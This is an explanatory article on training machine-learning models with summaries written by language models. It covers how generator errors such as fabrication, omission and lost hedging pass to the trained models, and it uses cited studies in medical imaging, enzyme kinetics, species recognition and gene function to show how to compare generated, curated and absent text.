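# Training models on summaries written by language models: how errors and biases carry over, and what to do about them

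## What it means to train on machine-written summaries

Many machine-learning tasks need training examples paired with text, such as a description of a picture, a diagnosis for a scan, or an account of what a customer likes. People used to write this text, but in recent years researchers have often used large language models instead. These programs, such as GPT and Llama, produce text by predicting one word fragment after another. The language model summarizes a document or record, and a second model trains on the summary. The practice has spread through medical imaging, online shopping, literature search and cell biology. Its obvious weakness is that the second model learns from whatever the first one wrote, including any mistakes.

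### From a clinical note to a trained model

Suppose a hospital wants a model that can recognise disease on chest CT scans. It has thousands of scans, each with a short note from the doctor who ordered it. One note reads, in full: "Cough for two weeks, smoker. CT chest please." This note is the *source*, the material the summary is supposed to be based on. The hospital gives the note to a language model, the *generator*, and asks it to describe the patient's condition in one sentence. That sentence is the *summary*. A *text encoder*, usually a ready-made model, turns the summary into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an *embedding* or *representation*. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The model the hospital wants is the *student*. It computes an embedding from the scan, and training adjusts the student until the scan's embedding is close to the summary's.

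The generator never receives the scan, and the student never receives the note. If the word "pneumonia" turns up in the summary, it came either from the note or from the generator's expectations about patients like this one, and no step in the chain checks which. (In other projects the source and the student's input are the same thing, as when a generator captions the very video clip that the student will later process.)

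The published work closest to this example is *Jolia* (Khlaut, Corbière and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model on 74,434 chest and abdominal CT scans. Each scan has a full radiology report, which is much more detailed than the smoker's note. GPT-5.2 breaks each report into single-sentence findings and assigns them to organs. A fixed text encoder embeds the text for each organ, and the student learns to match that embedding. A radiologist checked the findings from 50 chest examinations and found that 96.5% of the extracted findings were correct and that GPT-5.2 had extracted 93.8% of the findings it should have. This is about as accurate as this kind of text gets, and GPT-5.2 was only sorting what a radiologist had already written down.

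### Three jobs for the text

In the hospital's chain, the summary is an *alignment target*, a text whose embedding the student's representation has to match. "Alignment" here means only that the two representations lie close together, so a student can align perfectly with a false summary. In AI safety, the word usually means getting a system's goals and conduct to agree with human values.

The hospital could instead train the student to write. Given the scan, the student must reproduce the summary word by word, and the usual loss (the penalty that training tries to shrink) is *cross-entropy*:

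$$-\sum_k \log p(w_k \mid \text{scan}, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})$$

The penalty is large wherever the student gave a low probability to the word $w_k$ that the generator wrote. This method needs no text encoder, and the student learns the generator's phrasing and habits along with the content. In *Multimodal learning enables chat-based exploration of single-cell data*, Schaefer, Peneder and colleagues (2025) built CellWhisperer, a chat model of this sort that answers questions about gene activity in cells. They trained it on 106,610 conversations, and a language model wrote the more complex ones. CellWhisperer occasionally invents oddly specific sample origins, such as "T cells from an 85-year-old male", and Schaefer and colleagues think this is probably because the training text was full of such phrases.

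The generated text can also be just a *label*, such as "yes" or "no" for pneumonia. The student then learns to predict a category, again with cross-entropy, but over a few options instead of a whole vocabulary. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained hate-speech classifiers this way, using labels that GPT-5.2 gave to TikTok comments.

One project may use the same text in more than one way. *BIOVERSE* (Tsou, Ozery-Flato and colleagues, 2025) connects models of cells, proteins and small molecules to a language model. It trains the connecting layer either to make the language model reproduce a description or to match the description's embedding. Only the single-cell descriptions are machine-generated. The protein text consists of curated annotations with experimental support, so one training set can combine text from very different sources.

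### The contrastive loss, with a batch of three

Suppose training only pulled each scan toward its own summary. The student could then do tolerably well by putting every scan in the same spot, somewhere in the middle of all the summaries. The *contrastive loss*, whose standard form goes by the name InfoNCE, prevents this by also pushing each scan away from the summaries of other patients. For a batch of $N$ pairs it is

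$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,t_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of scan $i$ and $t_i$ is the embedding of its summary. The function sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number that magnifies differences in similarity. For each scan, the student model assigns a probability to each of the $N$ summaries, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct one. The contrastive loss is therefore itself a cross-entropy, with the other patients' summaries as the wrong answers.

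This example uses a batch of three scans and invented numbers. Scan A shows fluid around the left lung, and its summary mentions the fluid. Scan B shows clear lungs, and its summary reads "no acute disease". Scan C, from the smoker with the cough, also shows clear lungs, but the generator had almost no information and wrote "cough due to pneumonia". Partway through training, the similarities are as follows, with $\tau = 0.1$.

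| | Summary A (fluid) | Summary B (no disease) | Summary C (pneumonia) | Probability of own summary | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Scan B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Scan C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 1.41 |

Dividing scan A's scores by the temperature gives 5, 1 and 3. Their exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 20.1, which sum to 171.2. The scan's own summary therefore gets a probability of 148.4/171.2, or 0.87, and the scan's loss is the negative logarithm of that, 0.14. The student represents scans B and C alike, so their rows are identical and only the correct column differs. The loss for the batch is the average of the three scans' losses, 0.65.

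More than two thirds of that loss comes from scan C, the one case where the student disagreed with the summary and was right. The next update will pull scan C toward "pneumonia" with a relative strength of 0.76 (one minus the probability the student gave to scan C's own summary) and push it away from "no acute disease" with a strength of 0.67. The formula includes which summary came with which scan, but not whether the summary is true.

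Many projects also run the calculation in the other direction, matching each summary to its scan, and average the two results. In this batch the second direction gives 0.64. Khlaut and colleagues use both directions, for individual organs as well as for the whole scan. *FACE* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a system for recommending products, uses only one. It embeds the machine-written summaries once, before training, and keeps those embeddings fixed, so everything else has to adjust to them. Real batches are larger than three. CellWhisperer compares each gene-activity profile with its own description and 511 wrong ones at a time.

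### Why anyone does this

Expert text is scarce. In *LLM-Guided Diagnostic Evidence Alignment for Medical Vision–Language Pretraining under Limited Pairing*, Yan, Bai and colleagues (2026) note that good pairs of medical images and text are inherently limited, and they use a language model to extract the key findings from the reports that exist. In *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026), a domain expert took nearly six months to mark up 300 biomedical abstracts by hand, while a pipeline of inexpensive language models marked up more than 90,000 for under $150.

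Generated text is usually cheap, but less uniformly than that comparison suggests. For the TikTok comments, a human label cost about 8 cents and a GPT-5.2 label about a tenth of a cent. But *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) puts the price of a long annotation from GPT-5.2 Pro, a top commercial model, at about 36 cents, close to what crowdworkers cost. With a model run on one's own machines, the price was a quarter of a cent at most. The total cost also depends on how much text is generated. Schaefer and colleagues estimate 5,000 hours of GPU time (a GPU is the processor that does most AI computing) for writing their descriptions, while a complete training run of the matching model took less than 24 hours on a single GPU.

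Another reason to train on machine-written summaries, apart from cost, is that words carry knowledge the raw data lacks. A shop's purchase log, for example, lists customer numbers and product numbers but doesn't show that two of the products are science fiction novels. Ren, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Learning with Large Language Models for Recommendation*, had ChatGPT write a profile of each shopper and product from descriptions and reviews. They then matched the profiles' embeddings to embeddings learned from purchases, a step they justify with a theorem about shared information. The recommender found a larger share of the relevant products, with most relative gains between 3 and 6%. Performance fell when they shuffled the profiles among shoppers and products, which is decent evidence that the profiles' content contributed to the gain. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026),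 in *ProMax*, use such profiles to steer recommendations toward products a shopper has not yet tried, and warn that noise and redundancy in the profiles can contaminate training.

CellWhisperer applies the idea to biology. It used the open model Mixtral to condense the scattered database entries about each sample (tissue, disease, experimental method, project abstract) into a short description. This produced 1,082,413 gene-activity profiles, each paired with a description.

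SemCSE, a model for comparing scientific papers, shows how far one can get with a small generator and no human labels. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *SemCSE*, took 350,000 titles and abstracts and had Llama-3-8B continue each one from prompts such as "The main takeaway from our work is that". Two summaries of the same abstract form a matching pair, and a summary of some other abstract serves as the mismatch. The student here is itself a text encoder. Its main loss is a simpler relative of InfoNCE, the triplet loss:

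$$\max(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + 1)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two embeddings, $a$ and $p$ come from the same paper and $n$ from another. The penalty vanishes once the matching text is at least one unit closer than the mismatched one. Swapping in an InfoNCE-style loss left the average score on a standard set of 24 tasks almost unchanged (65.72 against 65.76).

When used to find a paper's abstract from its title among 6,000 candidates, SemCSE ranked the right one 2.47 on average, compared with 3.38 for NvEmbed-V2, a general-purpose encoder 43 times its size. In half of SemCSE's training pairs, one side was a real title or a real sentence from the abstract. When Brinner and Zarrieß trained on generated summaries alone, the average rank worsened to 6.04.

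### A vocabulary for what goes wrong

A *thin source* contains too little information to settle what the summary is asked to provide. The smoker's note is thin because it gives a symptom and a habit, while the hospital wants a condition. Hospital records with passages blacked out for privacy are also thin. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 100 summaries by GPT-4. The most common kind of invention was text that filled in the redactions, such as "headache". The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so its error rates are a poor guide to current models, but its categories of error remain more useful.

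An *omission* is information in the source that the summary leaves out. One of the GPT-4 summaries, for example, left out a heart murmur. Every summary leaves something out, so in practice people count only the omissions that matter for the summary's purpose. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which covers instructions for patients leaving hospital, limits the term to missing information that is necessary for safe and effective care.

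A *fabrication*, often called a hallucination, is something in the summary that the source does not support. In the worst case Williams and colleagues found, which again involved a redaction, GPT-4 filled the gap with vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. They use "hallucination" only when the correct value is absent from the note, and "inaccuracy" when the note contradicts the summary. "Fabrication" here covers both.

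*Lost hedging* means that a doubt expressed in the source disappears or becomes a plain statement. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, give a real case from a chest X-ray report. The radiologist listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition common in smokers, as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. The model Qwen3 paraphrased the report and presented the disease as the definite explanation. The paraphrase added no new fact, so a checker looking only for invented findings could easily pass it.

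Any of these errors can be random or systematic, and for training this distinction may matter more than the kind of error. The direction of a *random error* does not depend on the input. For example, if a note mentions fluid around a lung without giving the side, the generator might write "left" or "right" at random, so nothing in the scans predicts which way the mistake will go. A *systematic error* goes in the same direction for similar inputs, so a student can learn it. If the generator records every smoker's cough as obstructive lung disease, and smokers' lungs look different on a scan, the student can learn to report the disease whenever it detects signs of smoking.

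We often can't tell from error counts alone whether errors are random or lean in one direction. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a study of summaries of stroke procedures, about 45% of the fabrications put the blood vessel on the wrong side, but we can't tell from that figure whether the mistakes favoured one side. The direction is known for changes in certainty, where Belem and colleagues found that most models were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise the certainty of a text than to lower it.

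Writing more summaries of the same source may not help. Brinner and Zarrieß expect that a generator that misreads an abstract will misread it the same way in every summary. They find this reassuring because the summaries still match one another. They have a point for literature search, since a paper wrongly summarised as showing that a treatment works is still about that treatment. The repeated error is worse for the hospital, where fifteen summaries that all wrongly report pneumonia could teach the student model to find it in clear lungs.

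## Deciding whether to use generated summaries at all

A hospital worried about summaries that wrongly report pneumonia doesn't have to settle the matter by argument. It can train the same student three times: once with no text, once with text that people wrote or checked, and once with the generator's text. The scans, the training settings and the final test stay the same, so any clear difference in the results should come from the text. (A student that learns only by matching text needs some other training signal in the no-text run, such as diagnosis codes.)

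Comparing the results in pairs helps to locate a problem. If curated text does no better than no text, text of this kind may add little to the task. If curated text helps and generated text doesn't, the problem is probably in the generator or its sources. If generated text does better than no text but worse than curated text, the gap between the two types of text gives a rough idea of how much results could improve with better summaries.

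The no-text run is the easiest to skip, since a team that has already paid for a million summaries mostly wants to know which are best. Without it, the team can't tell whether even the best summaries are worth using. Each version also needs several runs with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices made during training), because the results of two runs on identical data can differ by more than the effect of the text.

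### Katalyst: generated text did worse than none

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. An enzyme's *turnover number*, written $k_{cat}$, is the largest number of molecules that one of its active sites can convert per unit of time. Measuring it is slow and expensive, so Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Katalyst*, trained a model to predict it from the enzyme's sequence, the molecules that enter and leave the reaction, and a text description of the enzyme. They set aside 5,332 of their 26,713 measured entries for testing.

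Katalyst uses a contrastive loss to match each sequence to its description, as in the hospital's chain. It also feeds the description into the final predictor, along with the sequence and the molecules. A bad description can therefore cause errors both during training and when the model makes a prediction.

Li and colleagues tried two sources of text. One was UniProtKB, a protein database with expert-curated entries. The other was the language model Qwen3-Max, which wrote its own descriptions of the same kind. They measured the error of the predictions as the root mean squared error,

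$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the base-10 logarithm of the true turnover number and $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction. An RMSE of 1 means, roughly, that a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of ten. The results below are averages over five training runs.

| Text on the enzyme's function | RMSE (lower is better) | Standard deviation of RMSE | Rank correlation (higher is better) |
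|---|---|---|---|
| Curated (UniProtKB) | 0.988 | 0.009 | 0.760 |
| None | 0.991 | 0.005 | 0.755 |
| Generated (Qwen3-Max) | 1.011 | 0.003 | 0.743 |

The generated text did worse than no text. This comparison, which Li and colleagues don't make themselves, combines two of their tables, one on sources of text and one on the effect of removing parts of the model. The comparison seems fair because the curated result is identical in both tables and they kept the loss weights and temperature fixed throughout.

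The differences are small. Curated text lowered the error by 0.003, about a third of the standard deviation across its own runs, which could easily be chance. Generated text raised the error by 0.020, more than four times the standard deviation of the no-text runs. This increases the typical error from a factor of about 9.8 to about 10.3, which is minor in practice but probably real. Generated text also did worse than curated text when describing the reaction an enzyme catalyses. The error was 1.018 with Qwen3-Max's version and 0.992 with UniProtKB's.

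An average can hide a group of cases where text matters a lot. When Li and colleagues sorted the test proteins into 20 groups by length, the error in the second-longest group was 1.01 with curated text and above 1.6 without it. The longest group had only two proteins, though, so the second-longest may also be small.

UniProtKB has no function text for some enzymes, so Li and colleagues entered "None" for those. The curated text still did better than the generated text, so leaving blanks compared well with filling them. A more direct test would keep the curated entries and have Qwen3-Max fill only the blanks, but they don't report one.

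The two sets of descriptions also differ in how much their lengths vary. UniProtKB's averaged 48.5 words with a standard deviation of 47.7, because curators write at length about some proteins and hardly at all about others. Qwen3-Max's averaged 39.4 words with a standard deviation of 7.3. It apparently wrote about as much on an obscure enzyme as on a famous one, which is a warning sign when there is little source material. A simple measure of variety, the share of distinct words in a description, would not have shown this, because it was higher for Qwen3-Max (0.885) than for UniProtKB (0.838).

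Li and colleagues also checked how closely each sequence's embedding matched the embedding of its own description. In one of the five runs with generated text, the match suddenly improved without any improvement in the predictions. They traced this to the embeddings bunching together. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 between different proteins and 0.48 between different descriptions. When embeddings are bunched like this, a protein's embedding is close to other proteins' descriptions as well as its own.

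The contrastive loss doesn't measure this kind of closeness. If we add the same amount to every similarity, the numerator and denominator in the formula grow by the same factor, so the loss doesn't change. In the batch of three scans from the previous section, raising all nine similarities by 0.3 would bring every scan nearer to its own summary and leave the loss at 0.65. Li and colleagues attribute the bunching to the regular structure of the generated text. That's plausible, though one run in five is weak evidence for it. It is enough to show that a team should choose its text by results on the task it cares about, not by how well the embeddings match.

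### What the generator has to work from

Katalyst tested one generator with one prompting method, and a different setup can reverse the result. In *BioCAP*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise species in photographs and put all the versions in one table. Their no-text baseline uses no captions but still matches each photo to its species name. For the generated versions, a model that can process images wrote a caption for each photo. The retrieval column shows how often the right text was among the first ten results for a photo.

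| Caption | Species classification (%) | Finding the text for a photo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 30.5 |
| Sentence from Wikipedia | 30.0 | 47.2 |
| Generated, plain request for a short description | 27.0 | 26.7 |
| Generated, request for visible traits | 30.8 | 44.6 |
| The same, plus example captions | 31.8 | 47.5 |
| The same, plus examples and facts from Wikipedia | 33.8 | 54.7 |

Generated captions can help classification, but a team that tried only the plain prompt would have concluded that they do harm, and one that tried only Wikipedia's text would have concluded that captions don't help. With only the photo to go on, the generator got a hummingbird's colours wrong and described an orchid as a bug-like shape on a stick. Wikipedia describes a species in general, while a good caption describes the individual bird or flower in the picture. When the generator had both, the Wikipedia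 facts gave it the right vocabulary and the photo showed which facts applied.

The gain could have come from the extra computing that captions require, so Zhang and colleagues also trained the no-caption model for twice as long. It still did clearly worse. Classification accuracy rose from 31.7% to 33.8% when the model writing the captions grew from 8 billion to 38 billion parameters, but only to 33.9% at 78 billion.

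They also ran a test close to the gap-filling one that Katalyst lacks. Wikipedia had usable descriptions for only 37.1% of the species and other groups in the training set. For the rest, the generator worked from the photo and the example captions. Adding the resulting captions raised accuracy from 46.6% to 48.8% on test species without a Wikipedia description, and from 38.6% to 45.3% on species with one. Filling the gaps helped here, probably because the generator still had a photo of the animal to describe. Qwen3-Max seems to have had no comparable evidence about each enzyme and to have relied on its general knowledge of biomedicine.

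Two studies of gene descriptions had similar results. In *When gene summaries reveal the answers*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) embedded descriptions of human genes and trained a simple classifier to predict each gene's functions. Their score is the chance that a function the gene is known to have ranks above one it isn't known to have, so 0.5 is guessing. For genes with one to ten publications, they removed summaries that a database had assembled automatically and left only the gene's symbol, which gave a score of 0.819. Replacing the summaries with descriptions by Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, gave 0.812. This is a second case in which generated text did no better than no description. Curated text from UniProt did far better, scoring 0.905 on the 1,938 of these genes where they could test it, 0.149 above the symbol alone.

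Some of that advantage may be circular. The test answers came from the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of gene functions, and UniProt's own curators had assigned 24% of the Gene Ontology's manual annotations for human genes. The problem is more obvious in the summaries from NCBI Gene, a US government database that many projects use as curated text. For 32.1% of the genes, the summary was a set of template sentences made from the Gene Ontology entries. Deleting those sentences lowered the score for little-studied genes by 0.078. Wu and colleagues call the sizes of these effects provisional because their scoring program mishandled ties. But the origin of the sentences isn't in doubt, and anyone comparing generated summaries with curated text needs to find out who wrote the curated text and from what sources, because it may score higher only by repeating the test answers.

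Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, gave the generator more source text. For each gene, they retrieved sentences from the biomedical literature and had GPT-4o summarise up to 40 of them. They then embedded the summaries and checked whether genes that share a function lie closer together than genes that don't, without training a student model. With these summaries and the four best text encoders, this held for 88.7 to 96.0% of biological processes, at least 98.6% of established pathways, 25.1 to 38.0% of gene sets from drug and genetic experiments, and 59.1 to 73.8% of sets of disease-related genes.

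NCBI's summaries did about as well as the retrieved descriptions on the first three kinds of gene set, but markedly worse on the disease genes. They were also worse at matching genes to written descriptions of their functions. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because GPT-4o wrote a separate description for each kind of test, including one about disease, while NCBI offers one general summary per gene. Still, being able to ask for the text you need is a real advantage of generating it. And if a third of NCBI's summaries contain Gene Ontology entries, it is more impressive than it looks that the retrieved descriptions matched NCBI's summaries on biological processes.

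The retrieved papers could also have contained the answers, so Tan and colleagues tested functions that entered the catalogues after their literature cutoff of October 2023. With OpenAI's encoder, genes still matched the right description for 97.8% of the new biological processes and 90.8% of the new pathways. This test reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a newly catalogued function can be based on older papers. GPT-4o is also a much stronger model than Qwen2.5-7B, so we can't attribute the whole difference between the two studies to retrieval.

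### Better at one task, worse at another

Generated text can also help a model on one task and hurt it on another. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained image and video models for Meta on billions of Facebook and Instagram posts. One of Meta's internal models wrote captions for the videos. Compared with users' own captions, these improved performance by 6% on MSR-VTT, a standard test of matching videos with descriptions. But training on the generated captions alone lowered performance by 4% on Kinetics, which tests whether a model can name the action in a clip.

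Mishra and colleagues give two explanations for the drop in performance on Kinetics: repetitive phrasing, which they found in about 3% of the video captions, and the loss of information from users' hashtags, which can name an action outright. The hashtags look like the better explanation. Rewriting the captions with a Llama model removed the repetition and improved retrieval by another 4%, but Mishra and colleagues mention no recovery on Kinetics from that step. Performance on Kinetics recovered when they trained on captions and hashtags together, weighted equally, and the gains in retrieval remained. An accurate caption can still omit information the task depends on, so it's worth keeping the original text in training even when the generated text is better overall.

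*SuperCLIP* (2025) describes a similar problem for still images. CLIP, a widely used model of images and text, tends to get worse as the share of long, detailed captions in its training data goes up, even though these captions contain more information. Earlier work had needed an extensive search to find a good mixing ratio, 0.8 to 0.2. *SuperCLIP* attributes the problem at least partly to the contrastive loss, which may not make full use of detailed text. It uses the contrastive loss for the short captions and an added classification loss for the long ones, which removed the need for a finely tuned ratio. So when generated text does badly in the three-way comparison, the training method may also be a cause.

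Human text is sometimes weaker training data than generated text. In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on video from head cameras worn by three infants, paired with what people around them were saying. Such speech often has little to do with the picture. In one clip of a chalk drawing, the speaker explains that they drew a coat on someone to protect him from the mud. GPT-4o's caption for the same clip is an invitation to the child to look at the cute chalk drawing.

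Replacing all the speech with GPT-4o's captions raised average accuracy on a set of tests for early childhood skills from 63.9% to 65.4% (guessing would give 31.8%). The average covers some larger changes in both directions:

| Test | Original speech (%) | GPT-4o captions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 47.3 | 52.6 |
| Remembering which pictures have appeared before | 90.8 | 99.9 |
| Telling where an object left the frame (exact answer) | 38.1 | 33.6 |
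| The same, with near misses counted as correct | 52.5 | 45.8 |

Filtering the original speech more strictly worked better than either option. Wang and colleagues had already filtered it, keeping only clips where an automatic score suggested that the words and picture belonged together. Average accuracy was 56.0% with no filtering and 67.3% with a stricter filter that kept less than half of the original pairs, which was higher than with the generated captions. Wang and colleagues give no error bars for these scores and don't report applying the stricter filter to GPT-4o's captions, which might have improved those too. They also instructed GPT-4o not to hedge and to make its best guess when it couldn't tell what was happening, so some of the captions are probably confident guesses. Even so, filtering takes very little work compared with captioning everything again, and a team with noisy human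 text should include a filtered version in the comparison.

### When generated text is a good bet

The case for generating text is strongest where none exists. BioCAP's photographs came with little more than species names, and hiring experts to describe ten million of them was unrealistic. Katalyst's enzymes, by contrast, already had curated text in UniProtKB. Where curated text covers only some of the data, the sensible starting point is to use it and leave the other entries blank, then test whether adding generated text to those entries helps.

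Without any curated text, the three-way comparison is harder, but a small version is still possible. The hospital could have radiologists describe a thousand scans and train all three versions on those. The result may not hold at full size, since a student trained on few scans might rely on the text more than one trained on many. The test would still show if the generated text makes the student worse than training it with no text.

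The source also has to contain what the summary must say. To check this before generating anything, a team can give a competent person fifty of the sources and the same instructions, and have them write the summaries from those sources alone. If that person often can't tell what to write, the generated summaries will be guesses. For the smoker's note, the hospital can ask only for what the note supports, such as "two weeks of cough in a smoker", or train on the scan without text.

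A generator's general knowledge can substitute for a source when much has been written about the subject. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's descriptions did better than a model of protein sequences for genes with more than 100 publications, but scored 0.037 lower for genes with one to ten. An average over all genes would obscure this difference, which is one reason to test subjects with little evidence separately from those with more.

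Finally, summaries are worth using only if they add information that is useful for the task. BioCAP's best captions improved the search for a photo's description by 24 percentage points, but species classification by less than 4. A hospital that wants doctors to search its scans by description has more to gain from summaries than one that wants a yes or no on pneumonia, for which a reliable label would be enough. This may also explain why even expert text barely changed Katalyst's average error, since a description of what an enzyme does will often omit how fast it works.

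## How summaries go wrong when the source says little

A hospital that uses generated summaries will give the generator notes of very uneven quality. Some run to a page, and others are as thin as the smoker's. The generator will write a fluent sentence for each, and a thin note can get exactly the same sentence as a detailed one.

### Weak and strong evidence in the same words

Take patients with fluid around one lung, and suppose the summary has to give the side. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a careful reader should assign to "right" after reading the note. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of "right" divided by the probability of "left":

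$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{note})}{P(\text{left}\mid\text{note})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{left})}\times\frac{P(\text{note}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{note}\mid\text{left})}$$

The first fraction after the equals sign is the *prior odds*, which reflect what the reader expected before opening the note. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable this note would be if the fluid were on the right with how probable it would be if the fluid were on the left. If the ratio is 1, the note doesn't help the reader tell which side the fluid is on.

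Suppose 60% of patients with fluid around one lung have it on the right, so the prior odds are 60/40, or 1.5. One patient's note gives only weak evidence for the right side, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. The odds become 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, and the probability is 1.8/2.8, or 64%. For another patient, the doctor tapped the chest and recorded a dull sound on the right. If that note has a likelihood ratio of 20, the odds become 30 and the probability 97%. A generator could easily summarise both notes as "fluid around the right lung". The student would then train on both summaries in the same way, although the first has a 36% chance of being wrong and the second only 3%.

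The way the generator guesses also affects the number of errors and their direction. If it always writes "right", the likelier side, it gets 36% of the weak notes wrong, and every error reports fluid in the right lung when it is in the left. If it writes "right" 64% of the time and "left" otherwise, it gets 46% wrong, but the errors divide evenly between the two directions.

Text-generation software can use *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable next word fragment, or *sampling*, which draws one at random according to the probabilities. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased changes in certainty by 9 to 20%, and that most of the extra changes made the text more certain. Greedy decoding is a common choice because its output is easier to repeat, but it may skew errors toward too much certainty.

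The rate of right-sided cases the generator learned in training may also differ from the rate among the hospital's patients. Suppose the learned rate is 90%. The generator's probability that the case is right-sided then rises from 64% to 92% for the weak note, but only from 97% to 99% for the strong one. A wrong rate does little harm when the evidence is good, but a summary of a thin source reflects that rate more than it reflects the patient.

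Training a model specifically to summarise can add to the problem. *MaxIM* (2026) analyses a summariser that is rewarded when its summaries help predict some outcome and penalised when they stray from how an ordinary language model writes. Once a summary contains what the prediction needs, further text leaves the reward unchanged, whether or not the source supports it. The penalty favours fluent, probable text, so the summariser fills the remaining length with plausible inventions. This argument is mathematical, not experimental, but it gives a reason to be wary of asking for a fixed length when sources vary in how much they say.

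Bayes' rule explains which details a generator fills in better than it explains why the generator leaves out a source's doubts. Belem and colleagues tested whether models make a scientific claim sound more certain when their prior confidence in it is higher, and found almost no relationship (a rank correlation of about −0.1). They suggest two other explanations but haven't tested them. Models may copy the conventions of a genre, such as the confident tone of science news, or the later stages of training may reward answers that sound decisive.

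### Rewriting 450 X-ray reports

In *The Slop Paradox*, Ansari (2026) measured how short medical texts change when a language model rewrites them. The texts were 450 chest X-ray reports from a collection that averages 41 words per report. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each one in three ways: as a summary for the patient's record, in a standardised format "suitable for training a clinical NLP system" (software that processes medical text), and as a clean example for a training dataset.

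Ansari used software to list the medical terms in each original report and check which ones were kept, and used 18 search patterns to count hedges such as "possible" and "cannot exclude". Ansari then measured the cosine similarity between each X-ray and its report using BiomedCLIP, a model that embeds both medical images and text. The average for the original reports was 0.361.

| | Summary for patient record | Standardised rewrite | Clean example |
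|---|---|---|---|
| Length compared with original | 0.68 times | 4.6 times | 3.7 times |
| Medical terms lost | 51.4% | 26.8% | 29.3% |
| Hedging lost | 43.7% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| Similarity to the X-ray | 0.336 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Fall in similarity | 0.025 | 0.165 | 0.149 |

The summaries lost half of the medical terms but were almost as similar to the image as the originals. The rewrites meant for training data kept more terms but were much less similar to the image. Ansari attributes this to the summaries keeping the main conclusion, while the rewrites add headings and explanatory language. Whatever the cause, a team that chose its text by similarity to the image would pick the summaries over the rewrites, even though the summaries lost more medical terms.

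The large falls in similarity may partly come from how it was measured. BiomedCLIP accepts only a limited amount of text, so Ansari cut each text off at 1,000 characters. A 41-word report fits easily, but one four times as long may not, and headings at the top could push the findings past the cutoff. Ansari argues that the cutoff can't explain the whole fall, because the clean examples are shorter than the standardised rewrites and their similarity fell almost as much. But the clean examples also exceed the limit, so this comparison doesn't rule out that explanation.

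The hedging figures also need care. Only 94 of the reports contained any of the 18 patterns. If a summary left out a doubtful finding, its hedge counted as lost, even though the summary had not presented the finding as fact. The patterns include "probable" but not "likely", so replacing "probable" with "likely" also counted as a loss. In the two longer versions, at least half of the 94 reports lost no hedging, and the average losses came from a minority that lost a lot.

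In Ansari's study, reports on rare conditions did not suffer more than reports on common ones. Ansari had expected them to, because rare material tends to suffer most when models train repeatedly on their own output. None of nine comparisons between rare and common conditions was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the slight trend was toward more damage in common conditions. The rare group included reports that also mentioned common conditions, which could have hidden a modest difference. Still, a hospital can't assume that checking reports on rare diseases will reveal the damage.

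The study used one generator and didn't train a student model, so it doesn't show how much any of this would harm one. It also didn't count fabrications. Expanding 41 words by these factors gives 150 to 190 words, and we don't know how much of the added text had any basis in the report. Some projects deliberately allow such additions. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) allows extra "clinically realistic detail" as long as it is consistent with the patient's history. That's reasonable for an imaginary patient, but a detail added to a real patient's scan report can be false even if it is consistent with everything in the note.

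### How often doubt disappears

Other studies report very different rates of lost hedging, partly because their tasks differ. When Belem and colleagues had models rewrite single sentences from radiology reports, the certainty changed in 12.5 to 38.3% of cases. When the models rewrote the whole findings section, it changed in only 2 to 5% of the sentences, partly because most sentences in a full report express no uncertainty.

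Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, found that newer models rarely turn a possible diagnosis into a confirmed one. They had a language model add a diagnosis to a patient's record as an unresolved possibility, then had other models summarise the hospital stay. The main model they tested included the diagnosis in its summary in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it doesn't. At most 0.6% of the summaries presented it as confirmed.

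The result on hedging is encouraging, but the diagnosis shouldn't have been there at all. A doctor reviewed 24 of the additions and judged that the record didn't support 14. Half of those 14 reached the summary, and the doctor thought five of them were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. As hospitals use more AI-written notes, a source that looks detailed may already contain another model's guesses, and readers won't be able to tell from careful wording where those guesses came from.

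Whether a summary keeps an expression of doubt depends partly on its wording. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, summaries removed conversational hedges. Formal hedges became relatively more prominent, but not enough to make up for the loss. A check that searches only for formal phrases like "cannot exclude" could therefore miss the removal of a doctor's "I think".

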